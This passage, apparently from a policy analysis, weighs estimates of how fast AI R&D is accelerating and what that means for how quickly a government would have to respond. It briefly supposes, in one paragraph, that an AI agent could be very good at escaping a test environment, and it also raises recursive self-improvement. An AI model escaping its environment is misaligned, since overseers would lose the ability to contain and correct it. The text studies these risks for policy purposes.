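AI developers may also make more progress in a given number of days than they used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, Anthropic would make as much progress in two weeks as it did in four weeks in the earlier period, so a government would have to respond in half the time to allow only as much progress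 as before.

The factor of two is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Two weeks now could therefore bring as much progress as 15 to 41 days did before. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, but outsiders cannot check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

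Mowshowitz (2026) takes the result very seriously in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. If that is right, taking three months to respond would be far worse in late 2027 than today, and the table would understate the problem.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) draws the opposite lesson from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own results on work that needs judgment support his conclusion. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

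Naam's objection probably matters less for deciding how fast a cutoff must be than for forecasting. AI has improved fastest at tasks with a clear measure of success, and breaking into a computer is that kind of task. An agent could be poor at choosing research directions and still be very good at getting out of a test environment.

A more basic weakness is that the time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how dangerous a model is. A model with twice the horizon is not twice as harmful, and one new ability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, could matter more than several doublings. The measurements are also too rough to track progress over short periods. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of METR's range was 2.3 times its best estimate, a bigger gap than three months of progress on the four-month doubling trend. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the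 31 longest tasks in that version of the test and estimated the rest.

Progress is also uneven. A developer may release nothing for two months and then a much better model in one day, so a two-week delay could include almost no progress or the whole jump.
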